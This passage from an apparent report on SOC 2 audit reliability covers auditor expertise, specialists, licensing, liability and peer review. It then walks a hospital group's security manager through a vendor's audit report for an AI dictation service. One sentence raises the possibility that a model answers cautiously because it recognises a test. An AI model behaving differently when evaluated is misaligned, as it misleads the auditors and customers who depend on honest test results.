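An honest and independent auditor may still not understand the system. Pawlicki says that an accountant who performs a SOC 2 examination needs deep expertise in subjects such as information security. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) gives the example of branch protection, a setting that stops programmers from changing a company's code without a colleague's approval. A checklist auditor confirms that the setting is on, while a better one looks for evidence that it stayed on all year, knowing that someone can turn it off for an afternoon.

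An accountant with a good grasp of computer systems could trace the history of a safety classifier's threshold setting without help. The accountant needs an AI specialist when the conclusion depends on a technical judgement, such as whether 3,000 test requests resemble what attackers send, or whether a model answered cautiously because it recognised the test.

Under ISAE 3000, an accountant who brings in a specialist remains solely responsible for the conclusion, and has to assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, agree on the scope of the work and judge whether the result is good enough. In Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026), a public report on a company that hosts online forums, the auditors follow the usual form in their letter, stating that the opinion is their responsibility and citing both the American standards and ISAE 3000.

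An accountant who can't follow the specialist's work may sign it on trust. For example, if a specialist relabels 200 of the host's test answers and disagrees with 14 of the labels, the accountant needs to know that it matters whether most of those 14 concern chemical weapons, but doesn't need to be a chemist to ask.

### Licensing, liability and peer review

Pawlicki answers the critics by arguing that licensed accountants work under constraints that other assessors don't have. State law reserves these examinations for them, and an unlicensed person who signs one breaks the law. In Delaware, for example, the accountancy board may fine offenders up to $10,000 for each offence and charge them for the investigation, according to Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025). Another section of the code allows any aggrieved person to file a complaint against a licensed firm.

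These powers deter only if somebody uses them. Zeltser doesn't know of any firm that has been disciplined for a lax examination. A hospital group that suspected a problem with a report would have trouble proving it, because the evidence is in the auditor's files.

Liability gives the customer little protection. IANS Research notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face legal exposure. The hospital group has no contract with the application company's auditor, so a claim against the auditor is harder, while the hospitals' patients can complain to them directly.

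Peer review is the most useful defence, because reviewers see the files and can compare one client's with another's. The AICPA also has specialists check some of the reviewers' work. But peer review happens after the reports have been issued, and a firm that never enrols is not reviewed. Pawlicki says that a licensed accountant who signs fraudulent reports without enrolling breaks state law.

Little research shows how often these audits are unreliable. Pawlicki says that most service organisations hire credible firms, but gives no figures. The lawyers on Mondaq suspect that fraud is unusual, but concede that nobody knows how widespread it is. Marcum's count of exceptions and customer controls in 193 reports shows what auditors wrote, but not whether they had done the work. Measuring audit quality would require repeating the tests behind a random sample of reports, or comparing the later breaches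 of companies with strict and lenient auditors.

*Compliance audit cycles* (2026), a July 2026 survey of 201 security and compliance practitioners, asks about certification in general and comes from a company that sells security-testing tools. In it, 51.2% thought that certification reflected their organisation's security continuously, while 41.8% thought it did so only just after an assessment. Of the first group, 51.2% would feel very confident of passing an audit the next day, compared with 16.7% of the second. These answers suggest that many practitioners expect standards to slip after an assessment, so a customer has good reason to ask what has happened since the last one.

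### Reading the application company's report

Suppose the hospital group's security manager receives the application company's SOC 2 Type 2 report on 20 March. It is 70 pages long, covers security and confidentiality for the calendar year just ended, and has a clean opinion. She could check it in this order:

1. Boundary. The description covers the web program, but the hospital's doctors want to dictate on the phone app, which it doesn't mention. Processing integrity isn't among the categories either, so the auditor wasn't asked to consider whether the notes are accurate. She limits the first trial to the web program and asks for separate evidence on the app.

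2. Period. The tests stop on 31 December, and the hospital plans to start in April. She asks what has changed. The company replaced the model in February, so the results for staff logins are still useful, but she needs new test results for the notes.

3. Carved-out suppliers. The report carves out the cloud host and assumes that it restricts staff access, deletes transcripts after 30 days and runs the safety classifier on every request and answer. The only related test in the table is that the auditor "inspected evidence of management's annual review" of the host's report. She asks which of the assumed controls the host's own auditor tested. The company can show her results for access and deletion but nothing for the classifier, and it doesn't know who approves the developer's updates. She asks it to send the host some harmful test requests every week and share the results.

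4. Customer controls. The description lists nine, about the average for a SOC 2 report. She writes a name beside each and gets stuck on two. Nobody at the hospital is responsible for reporting suspicious logins, and one ward shares a single account. The application company's clean opinion assumes that both controls work, so the hospital has to fix them before it starts.

5. Deviations. Staff removed 2 of 25 sampled leavers' logins late, after 19 and 33 days, in August and September. If the sample is typical, that is about 5 of the year's 60 leavers. On another page she finds that nobody did the access review for the third quarter, the check that should have caught the two open accounts. The auditor reported the two lapses separately, and together they are worse than either looks alone. She asks whether anyone used those accounts after the employees left. She also notices that the auditor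 tested the handling of security alerts by inspecting one alert. KPMG calls this the "test of one" fallacy, because one alert proves that the software produces alerts but not that staff dealt with them throughout the year.

6. Auditor. She looks up the firm's licence and asks for its latest peer review and the number of SOC 2 reports it signs each year. The letter is dated 9 January, nine days after the period ended. That is possible if the firm did most of its testing during the year, so she asks when the work took place. The vendor of the application company's compliance software introduced the auditor, and she asks who set the fee. The hospital already holds another supplier's report from the same firm, and she puts the two side by side. Similar letters don't trouble her, but the same risks and sample sizes for a catering-software company would.

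If the answers about the auditor are poor, she can ask the application company for a few of the underlying records and check them herself, since reading the report more closely won't make it reliable. For example, she can compare the dates on which 25 former employees lost their access with the departure dates in the personnel file.
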